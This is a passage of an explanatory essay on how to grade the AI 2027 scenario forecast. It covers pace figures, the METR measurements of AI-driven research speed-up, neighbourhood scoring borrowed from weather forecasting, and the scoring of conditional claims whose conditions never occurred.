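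The size of the effect among the forecasters doesn't apply directly here, because they were judging events they thought had less than a 1 percent chance, and an estimate of 40 percent can't triple. Each person also saw only one version, so the experiment compares groups and doesn't show any individual contradicting himself. People make the error much less often when they think in counts, for example by asking in how many of 1,000 futures each event happens.

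The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested what happens when experts work through scenarios themselves, and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), his book on an almost twenty-year study of expert predictions. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes an exercise on whether Canada would break up, from around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence. The experts first gave probabilities for the basic outcomes, which added up to 1.0, as they should. They then considered many narrower futures that combined separatist election wins, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of acrimony. The probabilities for these added up to 1.58 on average.

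The effect was strongest among the experts Tetlock called "foxes", who drew on many ideas and changed their minds more readily. He called those who applied one big theory to everything "hedgehogs". Foxes were generally the better forecasters, but in this exercise their totals reached 2.09. Foxes who specialized in the topic were the worst affected, according to Econlib (2006), which also mentions a similar exercise on the Japanese economy. In *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book, LeCompte adds that inflation was worse for scenarios of change than for scenarios of no change, and that it grew with the amount of detail.

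An obvious fix is to scale the probabilities back down until they add up to 1. Tetlock had his experts do this. The hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, but the foxes did not, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. Scaling can fail to restore the original forecast when only one outcome's probability has grown. Suppose an expert starts with 0.8 for Canada staying together and 0.2 for a break-up. She then imagines a dozen ways for it to break up, and their probabilities add up to 0.78. Scaling the new total of 1.58 down to 1 leaves the break-up at 0.49, more than double her original figure.

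Probabilities that total more than 1 are errors whether or not Canada broke up. The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence, and LeCompte describes it as limited. Econlib notes that the exercise raised the experts' probabilities for events that then did not happen, but if Canada had broken up, the same increases would have looked like good forecasting.

Nobody has measured whether writing *AI 2027* had this effect on its authors. Much of what they did should have encouraged it, including the tabletop exercises and the month-by-month writing. But Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI moved a year later while they were writing, and simple inflation would have moved it earlier. Readers may be more at risk, since most saw the finished story without working through the alternatives.

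### The multiple stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, uses the term *multiple stage fallacy* for breaking an outcome into stages, giving each a moderate probability, and concluding from the tiny product that the outcome is very unlikely. A critic who knows all this may be tempted to dismiss any scenario this way.

Yudkowsky's main example is "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", an August 2015 article by the forecaster Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50 percent chance of surviving each, or about 2 percent overall. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had survived four stages. By Silver's numbers he should have had a 25 percent chance of surviving the remaining two, but prediction markets gave him 74 percent. He went on to win the nomination.

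Yudkowsky finds three mistakes in arguments of this kind. The most important is failing to use conditional probabilities. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his chance of surviving the fifth should be above 0.5. If Trump's chances of surviving each stage, given that he had survived the earlier ones, were 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, his chance of surviving all six would be 12 percent, nearly eight times what it would be with 0.5 at every stage. Yudkowsky adds that people who know they should condition on earlier success still tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing one.

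Another mistake is to treat every stage as necessary when there are other ways to reach the same end. In *AI 2027*, for example, China could steal the model weights without mobilizing first. The remaining mistake is to avoid extreme probabilities. If ten stages each have a true probability of 95 percent, all ten will happen about 60 percent of the time, but a cautious forecaster who says 80 percent for each gets 11 percent. The error grows with the number of stages, and a motivated sceptic can always add more to lower the estimate.

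The first mistake can also affect the ten-step scenario. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each step has a 95 percent chance of happening if it is fast and a 65 percent chance if it is slow. Before anyone knows which it is, each step has an 80 percent chance, and multiplying the ten chances gives 11 percent, as before. But the chance that all ten happen is actually 31 percent, because fast progress would make every step likely. After four successes, the fifth step has a 90 percent chance, since progress is now probably fast. The average number of hits is still eight.

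The word "fallacy" is too strong if it means that multiplying the probabilities of the stages is itself wrong. The chain rule is a theorem, so the product is correct if the conditional probabilities are. Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, that he had left out other routes because one seemed far more likely than the rest, and that he would like to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy. A reader recalled that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used the method all the time.

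The Trump case is only one example, and Yudkowsky chose it after the surprise. Events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen. The gap between 25 and 74 percent is better evidence, because it suggests that Silver's stages were linked in a way his equal probabilities did not reflect.

### Both errors in the treaty example

The correct chance of a treaty in the A-B-C scenario is 0.206, so we can see how large each error is.

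Suppose a reader absorbed in the story gives the treaty a probability of 0.4, because it seems fairly likely once a company has automated its coding and the government has taken control of the company. That is the right probability if both earlier steps happen. But it is almost double the correct probability of a treaty whether or not they happen, and more than triple the correct probability of the whole story, which is 0.12.

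A sceptic instead judges the three stages separately and multiplies their probabilities to get 0.6 × 0.38 × 0.206 = 0.047. Each number is correct on its own, but the sceptic should have used the takeover's probability given automation and the treaty's probability given both, which gives 0.12. The sceptic also ignores the three other routes to a treaty, which together make up about 42 percent of the treaty's total probability.

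| Forecaster | Chance of a treaty | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reader carried along by the story | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.59 |
| Sceptic who multiplies | 0.05 | 0.19 | −0.67 |
| Someone who adds up all the paths | 0.21 | 0.16 | −0.51 |

The Brier score penalises the two errors about equally, while the log score penalises the sceptic more. Nobody could learn this from a single outcome, though, because in about four futures out of five there is no treaty and the sceptic gets the best score of the three.

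The two errors also bias a grade in opposite directions. A grader who finds the story persuasive expects too many hits, and so judges the author too harshly. A grader who multiplies cautious guesses expects too few, so almost any score looks respectable. An author whose scenario has failed could exploit the second error by splitting the story into more steps afterwards and pointing out how unlikely it was that all of them would happen. To prevent that, the grader should fix the list of steps before looking at the results. It also helps to ask someone who hasn't read the scenario for the probability of the final outcome and compare the answer with the total across all the paths, since a large gap means at least one of the two is wrong.

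## Deciding whether a step failed or only ran late

Some steps will not happen by their predicted dates. It seems harsh to count a step as failed if it happens two months late, but reasonable if it happens twenty years late, and graders need a rule for the cases in between. The distinction can decide the grade of the whole scenario, because a failed step may invalidate everything that depended on it, while a late step leaves the rest of the scenario intact.

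To grade a scenario like *AI 2027*, AI Futures Project has the forecaster write a detailed trajectory, wait a while, and then check whether events are roughly on track or "veering off in a different direction entirely". If they are on track, the forecaster estimates the speed of real progress relative to the scenario and moves the remaining dates to match, keeping the events in the same order. The forecaster decides whether a miss is a delay or a failure when checking if events are on track, but the team gives no number for how far events can stray before they are off track.

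### Turning a measurement into a pace figure

A pace figure is the speed of real progress divided by the speed the scenario described, so 0.5 means half as fast. The missed SWE-bench Verified prediction is a simple case. The best score on this test of fixing software bugs started at 72 percent and reached 74.5 percent by mid-2025, instead of the predicted 85. The simplest pace figure is the actual rise divided by the predicted one:

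(74.5 − 72) / (85 − 72) = 2.5 / 13 = 0.19

By this measure, progress was about a fifth as fast as in the story. The team keeps its own figures in a spreadsheet. Its February post explains what the values mean but not how to calculate them, so the 0.19 is an illustration and may differ from the team's number.

The figure also depends on when the grader checks the score. By the end of 2025 the best score was 81 percent, a rise of 9 points. If the clock starts at publication in April 2025 and "mid-2025" ends with August, the story's pace was 13 points in five months, or 9 points in about three and a half months. The actual 9-point rise took up to nine months, which gives a pace of about 0.38, double the earlier figure for the same prediction. Scores jump when companies release new models, so a grader who checks just before a release will find a much slower pace than one who checks just after.

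If a quantity eventually reaches the predicted level, it is better to compare the times directly. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out. In the story, the leading companies reach $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI was at $500 billion in October, after six months, so the pace was 2/6, or about 0.33. This calculation doesn't assume that the value grew in a straight line, but a grader can't do it until the quantity reaches the predicted level.

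### Turning a pace figure into a date

If every part of the story slows by the same factor, a step's new date is:

start date + (months from the start to the step in the story) / pace

*AI 2027* depicts a "takeoff" from full coding automation to superintelligence over the course of 2027, starting about 21 months after publication and ending about 33 months after. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, the takeoff would start after 32 months and end after 51, or in December 2027 and June 2029. In February, AI Futures Project did its own conversion and got late 2027 to mid-2029.

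| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.50 | October 2028 | October 2030 |

The team did not fully trust this conversion because it expected growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow. When it ran its forecasting model with the 65 percent pace and that slowdown, the takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. It started earlier than Kokotajlo's own median of 2029 for full coding automation, but lasted two years, about twice as long as he expected.

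Another difficulty is that the world can be behind a scenario's schedule even if progress is as fast as the scenario predicted. Suppose that 12 months after publication, the world has reached the point the story reached after 8. Progress may be two-thirds as fast as predicted, in which case the gap will keep growing and a step due in month 24 will arrive in month 36. Or the authors may have been right about the speed but misjudged the starting point by four months, in which case the step will arrive in month 28. To distinguish between these explanations, the grader needs at least two measurements, some months apart, that show whether the gap is growing.

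AI Futures Project faced this problem with *AI software R&D uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up the software side of AI research. After publishing, the team decided that uplift in early 2025 had been lower than it had assumed. As a result, its estimate for the end of 2025 was only about as high as its original estimate for the start of the scenario.

Some invented numbers show how this affects a pace figure. Suppose uplift in the story rises from 1.2 to 1.4 over nine months. The forecasters later revise the starting value to 1.05, and after nine months they estimate the real value at 1.2. The pace is zero if measured from the published starting value, because uplift is still 1.2, but 0.75 if measured from the revised one, because uplift has risen by 0.15 compared with 0.2 in the story. In August 2026 the team wrote that this was a real way in which the world was behind schedule, but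 that "pace" was a less natural description of it than of the other measures. It would be clearer to report separately how far the world is behind the published level and how fast it has moved since.

### February 2026: four averages and two curves

The headline figure for quantitative progress in the February grading was about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The team grouped 15 predictions into categories. Averaging the categories gave 58 to 66 percent, depending on whether the team used means or medians. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent.

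The gap arose because 7 of the 15 predictions were about compute, which was mostly growing on schedule. If those seven each had a pace of 1.0, and the other eight, two in each of four other categories, each had a pace of 0.5, the average of the predictions would be 11/15, or 73 percent, but the average of the five categories would be 60 percent. Averaging the predictions gives compute nearly half the weight, rather than the fifth it gets when the categories are averaged.

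The team preferred the category average because most of their uncertainty was about what AI can do with a given amount of compute, and because capabilities can be measured directly. That reasoning is sensible, but it would be more convincing if the team had published the weights with the scenario, since they make a large difference to the dates. The takeoff starts in April 2028 at a pace of 0.58 and in May 2027 at a pace of 0.84.

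Averaging paces is also a problem because arrival times depend on one divided by the pace. If one step has a pace of 1.0 and another has a pace of 0.5, the average is 0.75, and a step due after 21 months would arrive after 28. But averaging the two arrival times, 21 and 42 months, gives 31.5. If the next step needs both of the others to be finished, it has to wait the full 42 months, so one slow but essential input can delay the scenario even when the average pace looks acceptable.

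Whether progress looks late can depend on the forecast curve used for comparison. METR measures AI's *time horizon*, the length, in human working time, of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability. The 80 percent horizon for coding tasks was rising at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the team's April 2025 model, chosen from the runs in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The same measurements gave only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the team had shown readers, because that curve contained an error. For a step due in March 2027, the first ratio implies arrival in about February 2027 and the second about a year later.

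Which curve to use depends on the purpose of the grade. A grader scoring the forecast should use the published curve and record 0.66, because readers saw that curve and had no reason to doubt it. Someone who wants to know when a superhuman coder will arrive should prefer the curve the model actually produced. AI Futures Project reported both figures and added that a newer version of its model would have given one in between.

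### August 2026: a faster pace on a shorter list

In August the estimate rose to between 70 and 90 percent, again depending on the choice of measures and averages, but the team had changed the list of predictions. It had dropped older ones, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and the late-2025 compute figures, and left out the compute budget of the leading Chinese company for lack of data. It also now graded uplift inside AI companies separately from uplift available to the public.

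Dropping old predictions makes sense for estimating the current pace of progress, since the mid-2025 SWE-bench shortfall is out of date by August 2026. But it makes the new figure hard to compare with February's. Removing a slow benchmark raises the average and removing compute predictions that were on schedule lowers it, so nobody can tell from the two headline numbers how much of the rise came from faster progress. A grader who changes the list should score both the old and new lists once, on the same date.

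Taken at face value, the two headline figures imply a recent speed-up. Nine months after publication, a pace of 0.65 puts the world at month 5.9 of the story. After 16 months, a pace of 0.75 puts it at month 12. So the world covered about six months of story in seven months of real time, a pace of nearly 0.9. A prediction of August's position based on February's 65 percent would have been slightly too low.

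Kokotajlo used the August pace figure to forecast when an "Automated Coder" would arrive. A pace of 75 percent implied mid-2027, and 60 percent implied early 2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* defines an Automated Coder as an AI so good at coding that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. Three other methods had given him similar dates. The pace method rests on a single story, and he gave it modest weight, moving his forecast one month earlier.

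The uplift estimates were very uncertain. A METR study found that AI made software developers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, but METR thought those numbers were too low because enthusiasts had been less willing to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic had an average of 4, and Kokotajlo settled on 2. Since an uplift of 1 means no help, the extra speed could have been anywhere from 4 to 300 percent, and a pace figure calculated from it is unlikely to be precise.

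### November 2026: ahead of the story

Three months later, the measure that had been furthest behind in most respects appeared to be ahead. The new evidence came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use.

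METR's main measurement was AECI, Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration was due to AI, and thought that other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

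Lifland and colleagues translated this into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7. The obvious calculation gives a slightly different answer. "Twice as fast" means 100 percent extra speed, and 80 percent of that would make the AI-driven part 1.8. There are two simple ways to get 1.7 instead. One is to start from the measured 1.9:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

The other is to treat the causes as factors that multiply together to make 2, and give AI 80 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale:

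2^0.8 = 1.74

The remaining causes then account for a factor of 2^0.2, or 1.15, and 1.74 × 1.15 = 2. The two methods give similar results here, but they differ more at the top of METR's range, where the AI-driven part of a threefold acceleration is 2.6 by the first method and 2.4 by the second.

A grader comparing 1.7 with the story also has to check that both numbers describe the same thing. *AI 2027* has an uplift of 1.9 by the end of 2026, but only for software research, while METR measured the overall growth of capabilities. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that capabilities grow because companies use more training compute and because researchers find better methods, and that AI mainly speeds up the search for methods. She estimates that better methods would have to come 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Ajeya Cotra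 works at METR but was writing for herself and had no part in the assessment.

On the same assumptions, an overall speed-up of 1.7 requires methods to improve about 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast. In the story, that multiple doesn't reach 1.9 until the end of 2026, so the world was ahead of the story in November. Lifland and colleagues put the lead at five months, which would place the world at roughly April 2027 in the story. In August, that much acceleration had been very unlikely even under their most aggressive model.

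Because researchers need compute to test their ideas, speeding up their labor speeds up overall progress by less. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress would take a labor speed-up of four to nine times, and perhaps ten by now, since the easier discoveries have already been made. Anthropic's staff estimate their own labor speed-up at about twelve times. If a scenario's author writes only that "AI doubles the speed of research", the scenario could be early, late or on time depending on which of these speeds the author meant.

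The five-month lead is also less certain than it sounds. If Anthropic's overall acceleration were 1.3, the low figure that would not have surprised METR, the same calculation would give a software speed-up of only about 1.4 to 1.5, and the world would be behind the story. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, which would also put the world behind. METR suggests this estimate is lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

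Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complex work.

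The reversal partly reflects better information about the preceding year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at publicly released models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, without a lasting change in speed. The company's unreleased models rule that out. A grader using public evidence in August could have made no mistakes and still reached a verdict that internal data would overturn in November.

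### Behind and ahead at the same time

The August and November findings can both be true, because the world can be behind a scenario's timeline and still be moving faster than the timeline requires. If the world takes 16 months to reach month 12 of the scenario, it is four months behind. If it then covers a month and a half of the scenario every month, it will catch up in eight months.

Different measures can also give conflicting results in the same month. Eleven days after Lifland and colleagues announced the five-month lead, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared the *AI 2027* time-horizon curve with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI in their own work. At 80 percent reliability, the curve was 111 times as high as OpenAI's internal horizon and 114 times as high as Google's. A factor of 111 is nearly seven doublings, so if the horizon doubled every four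 months, the world would be more than two years behind the scenario.

The original prediction was a curve for METR's benchmark tasks, while Naam's data is about everyday research, which is much messier, so Naam's comparison is not a clean test of that prediction. It is more relevant to the story's assumed link between doing well on long benchmark tasks and being able to do long research projects at a company. If that link is weak, AIs could reach every benchmark step on time and still automate research late.

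| Measure in *AI 2027* | Graded at | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified score | Mid-2025 | 0.19 of the predicted rise |
| $500 billion valuation | October 2025 | A third of the predicted pace |
| Leading company's revenue | End of 2025 | Slightly ahead |
| Coding time horizon on METR's tasks | Early 2026 | 1.04 or 0.66 of the predicted pace |
| AI-driven acceleration | November 2026 | About five months ahead |
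| Time horizon in everyday company research | November 2026 | Over 100 times too short |

These results vary too much to describe as a single scenario running at one speed. An average of 65 or 75 percent is still a useful summary, but stretching every date by that amount assumes that the slow parts won't delay the fast ones. That assumption is weakest in the later chapters, where each AI system helps to build the next. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small changes in acceleration can become "dramatic differences in when or how things happen". In February, the *AI 2027* team guessed that it would be difficult to be highly confident by the end of 2026 about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

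### When calling a miss a delay is fair

A critic can object that this method makes a scenario impossible to refute. Any event that hasn't happened yet might still happen, so an author can always say that the story is running at 65 percent speed, then at 50, then at 30. As a mild example, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI company leaders' forecasts did pretty well if readers took "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months". That may be a good rule of thumb for interpreting their forecasts, but as a grading standard it lets a forecast take up to three times as long as stated, and Todd chose the range after seeing the results.

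The objection holds if the author can choose the delay after the fact, but not if the forecast included a uniform, limited delay from the start.

A *uniform* delay applies one pace to all the steps, or at least to all the steps of one kind, such as technical progress or politics. The grader can test for one by estimating the pace from half of the steps and checking whether it predicts the dates of the other half. If an author needs one pace for benchmarks, another for valuations and a third for hacking skills, which arrived about a year early, the delays just restate the errors without explaining them.

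Using the same pace for every step also stops a grader from extending some deadlines and not others. For example, "China Wakes Up" was graded a miss, but at August's pace of about 75 percent, a step due in July 2026 isn't due until December. Either the chapter was late rather than missed, or the team didn't think the pace of AI progress applied to decisions by the Chinese government. The second view is reasonable, but it requires a separate pace for political steps.

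A delay also needs a limit, because a predicted event with no deadline can never be graded as failed. *AI 2027* allows that events in 2027 could go up to five times slower than it describes, but that margin is too wide to help much as a limit. It would stretch the one-year takeoff to five years and give the forecast credit for almost any date.

A grader has to set the limit on how late a step can be beforehand, like the list of steps. This applies to hostile graders too, who can otherwise refuse any tolerance and fail a scenario because a step came two weeks late. Weather forecasters have had to set such limits for decades.

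### How weather forecasters grade a misplaced storm

Suppose a forecaster divides a map into small squares and predicts a storm in one of them, but the storm forms one square to the east. Scored square by square, the forecast has two errors, a false alarm in the predicted square and a miss in the square where the storm formed. A rival who predicted no storm anywhere has only one error, the miss. The better forecast therefore gets the worse score, which meteorologists call the *double penalty*. This became a serious problem as weather models grew more detailed, since a detailed model can produce a realistic storm in slightly the wrong place.

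Dates have the same problem. Suppose an author gives a cyberattack a probability of 1 in February and 0 in every other month, and it happens in April. Scoring the forecast month by month gives squared errors of 1 for February and 1 for April, a total of 2. Someone who gave 0 for every month would have a total of only 1, despite having ruled out the attack.

*Neighbourhood methods* solve this by comparing areas instead of single squares. One of the best known is the *fractions skill score*, which Nigel Roberts and Humphrey Lean of the UK's Met Office introduced in 2008. The grader draws a window around each square and finds the fraction of squares in that window with a predicted storm, F, and the fraction with a real one, O. The score adds up the results for all the windows:

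score = 1 − [sum of (F − O)²] / [sum of F² + sum of O²]

A perfect forecast scores 1. A forecast whose windows never overlap with those of the real storm scores 0.

The same method works for dates, with months in place of squares. For the February forecast and the April attack, each window covers five months and is centred on one of them. The windows centred on December through April include the predicted attack, so F is 1/5 for those five and 0 for the rest. The windows centred on February through June include the real attack, so O is 1/5 for those five and 0 for the rest. F and O differ in the four windows centred on December, January, May and June. The top of the fraction is therefore 4 × 1/25 = 0.16, the bottom is 10 × 1/25 = 0.40, and the score is 1 − 0.16/0.40 = 0.6.

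For a single event, the formula for the score simplifies to 1 − *d*/*n*, where *d* is how many months early or late the event is and *n* is the width of the window in months. If *d* is larger than *n*, the score is 0.

| Window | Two months late | Five months late | Never happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 months | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 months | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 months | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0 |
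| 11 months | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0 |

The last column matters most for a scenario. Widening the window gradually gives credit for a late event, but never for one that doesn't happen.

Meteorologists commonly count a forecast as useful at a given window size if it scores at least 0.5 plus half the fraction of the map that the real storms covered. For one event in a 24-month scenario, the threshold is about 0.52, so the timing error can be at most a little less than half the window. An author who declares an 11-month window accepts a delay of up to five months and counts a six-month delay as a failure.

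A wide window also makes a claim easier to get right. If an event has a 2 percent chance each month, the chance that it happens at least once is about 10 percent in a five-month window and 38 percent in a 24-month window. The grader should compare the forecast with that background chance and give less credit for a hit in the wider window.

Scenarios, like storm forecasts, get less precise further into the future. A fixed window of a few months would be generous for a step due next spring and strict for one due in three years. But a tolerance purely proportional to the time since publication is too strict for early steps. The $500 billion valuation was only four months late, but that was three times as long as the story allowed. One workable rule would allow a delay of half the time from publication to the step's due date, or three months, whichever is longer.

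Under that rule, the best SWE-bench Verified score had to reach 85 percent by the end of November 2025, but it was still 81 percent at the end of the year. The valuation was due by September and missed that deadline by a month. Nobody declared the rule in April 2025, so it is only an illustration for those two claims, but a grader can adopt it now for the steps that are still open. Full coding automation, due at the start of 2027, would have until mid-November of that year. At February's pace of 65 percent, it would arrive in December 2027 and count as a failure. At August's pace of 75 percent, it would arrive in August 2027 and count as late.

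## Scoring later steps whose condition never came about

Once a step has missed even its extended deadline, the grader must decide what to do with the claims that depended on it. One model comes from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who treated probabilities as the prices a person would accept for bets. He defined conditional probability through a bet that is refunded if the condition isn't met.

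### Called-off bets

In a *called-off bet* on B given A, the bettor buys a ticket for a price *q*. The ticket pays $1 if A and B both happen, and nothing if A happens without B. If A doesn't happen, the seller refunds *q*. A person's probability for B given A is the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket.

In the A-B-C scenario, A is automated coding and B is a government takeover. The author thinks there is a 0.3 chance of both, a 0.3 chance of A without B, and a 0.4 chance that A doesn't happen. The ticket gains 1 − *q* in the first case, loses *q* in the second and breaks even in the third, so the fair price satisfies:

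0.3 × (1 − q) = 0.3 × q

This gives *q* = 0.5, the conditional probability of B given A. The 0.4 drops out because the fair price depends only on what happens if the bet stands, not on how likely it is to be called off.

De Finetti also showed that an opponent can guarantee a loss for anyone who sets a different price. Suppose the author keeps the same probabilities for A (0.6) and for A and B together (0.3), but would pay 60 cents for the called-off ticket. The opponent can then offer three trades, each at a price the author considers fair.

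| Author's trade | A and B | A without B | No A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buys the called-off ticket for 60¢ | +40¢ | −60¢ | 0 |
| Buys a ticket paying 60¢ if A happens, for 36¢ | +24¢ | +24¢ | −36¢ |
| Sells a ticket paying $1 if A and B happen, for 30¢ | −70¢ | +30¢ | +30¢ |
| Total | −6¢ | −6¢ | −6¢ |

On the day of publication, a grader can check whether an author's probabilities are consistent with each other. If a claim's condition later fails, this is the only check the claim will get.

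Metaculus (2023), a forecasting website, applies the refund rule to what it calls *conditional pairs*. Each pair has a parent question, such as whether Microsoft's search engine Bing would reach 5 percent of the market by March 2024, and a child question, such as whether the market value of Google's parent company, Alphabet, would fall below $1 trillion by 2025. Forecasters gave Alphabet's fall a 56 percent chance if Bing reached 5 percent and a 44 percent chance if it did not. Once the parent question has an answer, Metaculus scores only the matching forecast. If Bing falls short and Alphabet's value falls below $1 trillion anyway, the 44 percent forecast gets a Brier score of 0.31 and the 56 percent forecast gets no score.

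Counting void claims as false changes what the author's probability means, though it may seem stricter because the events in the story didn't happen. If "B follows A" counts as true only when A and B both happen, the author gets the best expected score by writing 0.3, the probability of both. Some graders might prefer the convention in elementary logic, where "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. The author should then write 0.7. The distortion grows as the condition becomes less likely.

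| Treatment of void claims | Best number to write if A has probability 0.6 | Best number if A has probability 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as false | 0.30 | 0.025 |
| Count as true | 0.70 | 0.975 |
| Leave unscored | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In all six cases, the author believes that B has a 0.5 chance of following A, but has a reason to say so only in the last row.

### Scoring the treaty example

In the invented outcome, the company didn't automate its coding, the government took control anyway and no one signed a treaty. If the author published only the narrated path, the grader has very little information for scoring the later steps.

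| Claim in the story | Probability | Result | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: the company automates its coding | 0.6 | Did not happen | 0.36 |
| B: the government takes control, if A | 0.5 | Void | None |
| C: governments sign a treaty, if A and B | 0.4 | Void | None |

The score of 0.36 is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by giving a probability of 0.5, but it covers only one claim. The author gets no credit for the takeover, because the story predicted it only as a consequence of automation.

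Now suppose the author had also published the probabilities for the other branches. The grader can then score every step, whichever path events take.

| What happened | Probability the author gave it | Log score | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No automation | 0.4 | −0.916 | 0.36 |
| Takeover, given no automation | 0.2 | −1.609 | 0.64 |
| No treaty, given only a takeover | 0.7 | −0.357 | 0.09 |
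| Whole path | 0.056 | −2.882 | |

The three log scores add up to the logarithm of 0.056, about −2.88. The expected score under the author's own probabilities was −1.74, and someone who knew nothing and gave each of the eight paths an equal probability would have scored −2.08. The author did badly, but not astonishingly so, since this path and the three less likely ones had a combined probability of 14 percent.

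The grader could also have scored the takeover by its overall probability, 0.38, which combines the futures with and without automation. That gives a Brier score of (0.38 − 1)² = 0.38 (the match is a coincidence), against 0.64 for the conditional probability of 0.2. Both scores are legitimate, but for different forecasts. The 0.38 was the author's probability, on publication day, that the government would take control. The 0.2 was the author's probability that it would do so if automation failed, and this forecast was less accurate.

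The choice matters because two forecasters can agree on the overall probability of each event and still disagree about how the events are related, which Metaculus gives as a reason for using conditional pairs. Suppose a rival gave A, B and C the same overall probabilities as the author (0.6, 0.38 and 0.206) but treated them as independent. The rival would have given the actual path a probability of 0.4 × 0.38 × 0.794 = 0.121, for a log score of −2.11. The author's extra loss of 0.77 relative to the rival comes entirely from beliefs about how the events are related. The author thought that a takeover was unlikely without automation and that a takeover would make a treaty more likely, but a takeover happened without automation and there was no treaty.

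An author who doesn't publish forecasts for the other branches avoids this loss. Here that would have helped the author, because the 0.2 was the worst of the three forecasts. But if the author had privately given a takeover without automation a 0.7 chance, publishing it would have earned a good Brier score of 0.09. When the forecast is unpublished, the grader can't tell whether it was good or bad.

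The theft of model weights in *AI 2027* raises the same difficulty, because China could steal them with or without a national push. If the push never happens, a grader would need either the authors' overall probability of a theft or their probability of a theft without a push. *AI 2027* gives neither, so a grader can record whether the theft happened but can't give the forecast a Brier score.

### Claims that nothing will test

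Leaving void claims unscored has a drawback. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, distinguish two ways a conditional forecast can be right. It is *observationally correct* if it gives the true probability under every condition that has some chance of arising after the forecaster publishes, and *counterfactually correct* if it does so under the conditions that have no chance of arising.

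As long as the forecast doesn't influence which condition arises, a strictly proper rule such as the Brier score rewards the first kind of correctness but not the second. If a condition can't arise, the forecaster gets the same score for saying 1 percent or 99 percent, because nobody will compare the number with an outcome.

Few conditions in an AI scenario are strictly impossible, but the incentive to state honest probabilities weakens long before that point. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for misstating a probability is the square of the misstatement multiplied by the chance that the condition arises. Suppose an author believes 0.5 but writes 0.9 because it makes a better story. If the condition has a 60 percent chance, the average penalty for the exaggeration is 0.16 × 0.6 = 0.096. If the condition has a 1 percent chance, the average penalty is 0.0016, which will hardly deter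 an author who wants attention.

An author can avoid being scored by making claims depend on unlikely conditions. If ten alarming claims each depend on a different, independent event with a 5 percent chance, there is about a 60 percent chance that none of the claims is ever scored. The author can even look skilful, because honestly giving each condition a probability of 0.05 gets a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0025 every time one fails to happen.

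The grader should publish the number of void claims next to the score. It also helps to compare that number with what the author expected. If an author makes 20 conditional claims and gives each condition a 70 percent chance, about 6 claims should end up void. If 15 do, the author has misjudged the conditions, even if the remaining 5 claims score well on average. However, several conditions may have failed for the same reason.

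Comparing two forecasters requires more care. Suppose Ruth and Paul each make four predictions about AI, but Ruth's last two are conditional on a Chinese national push that never happens.

| Claim | Ruth's Brier score | Paul's Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 3 | Void | 0.36 |
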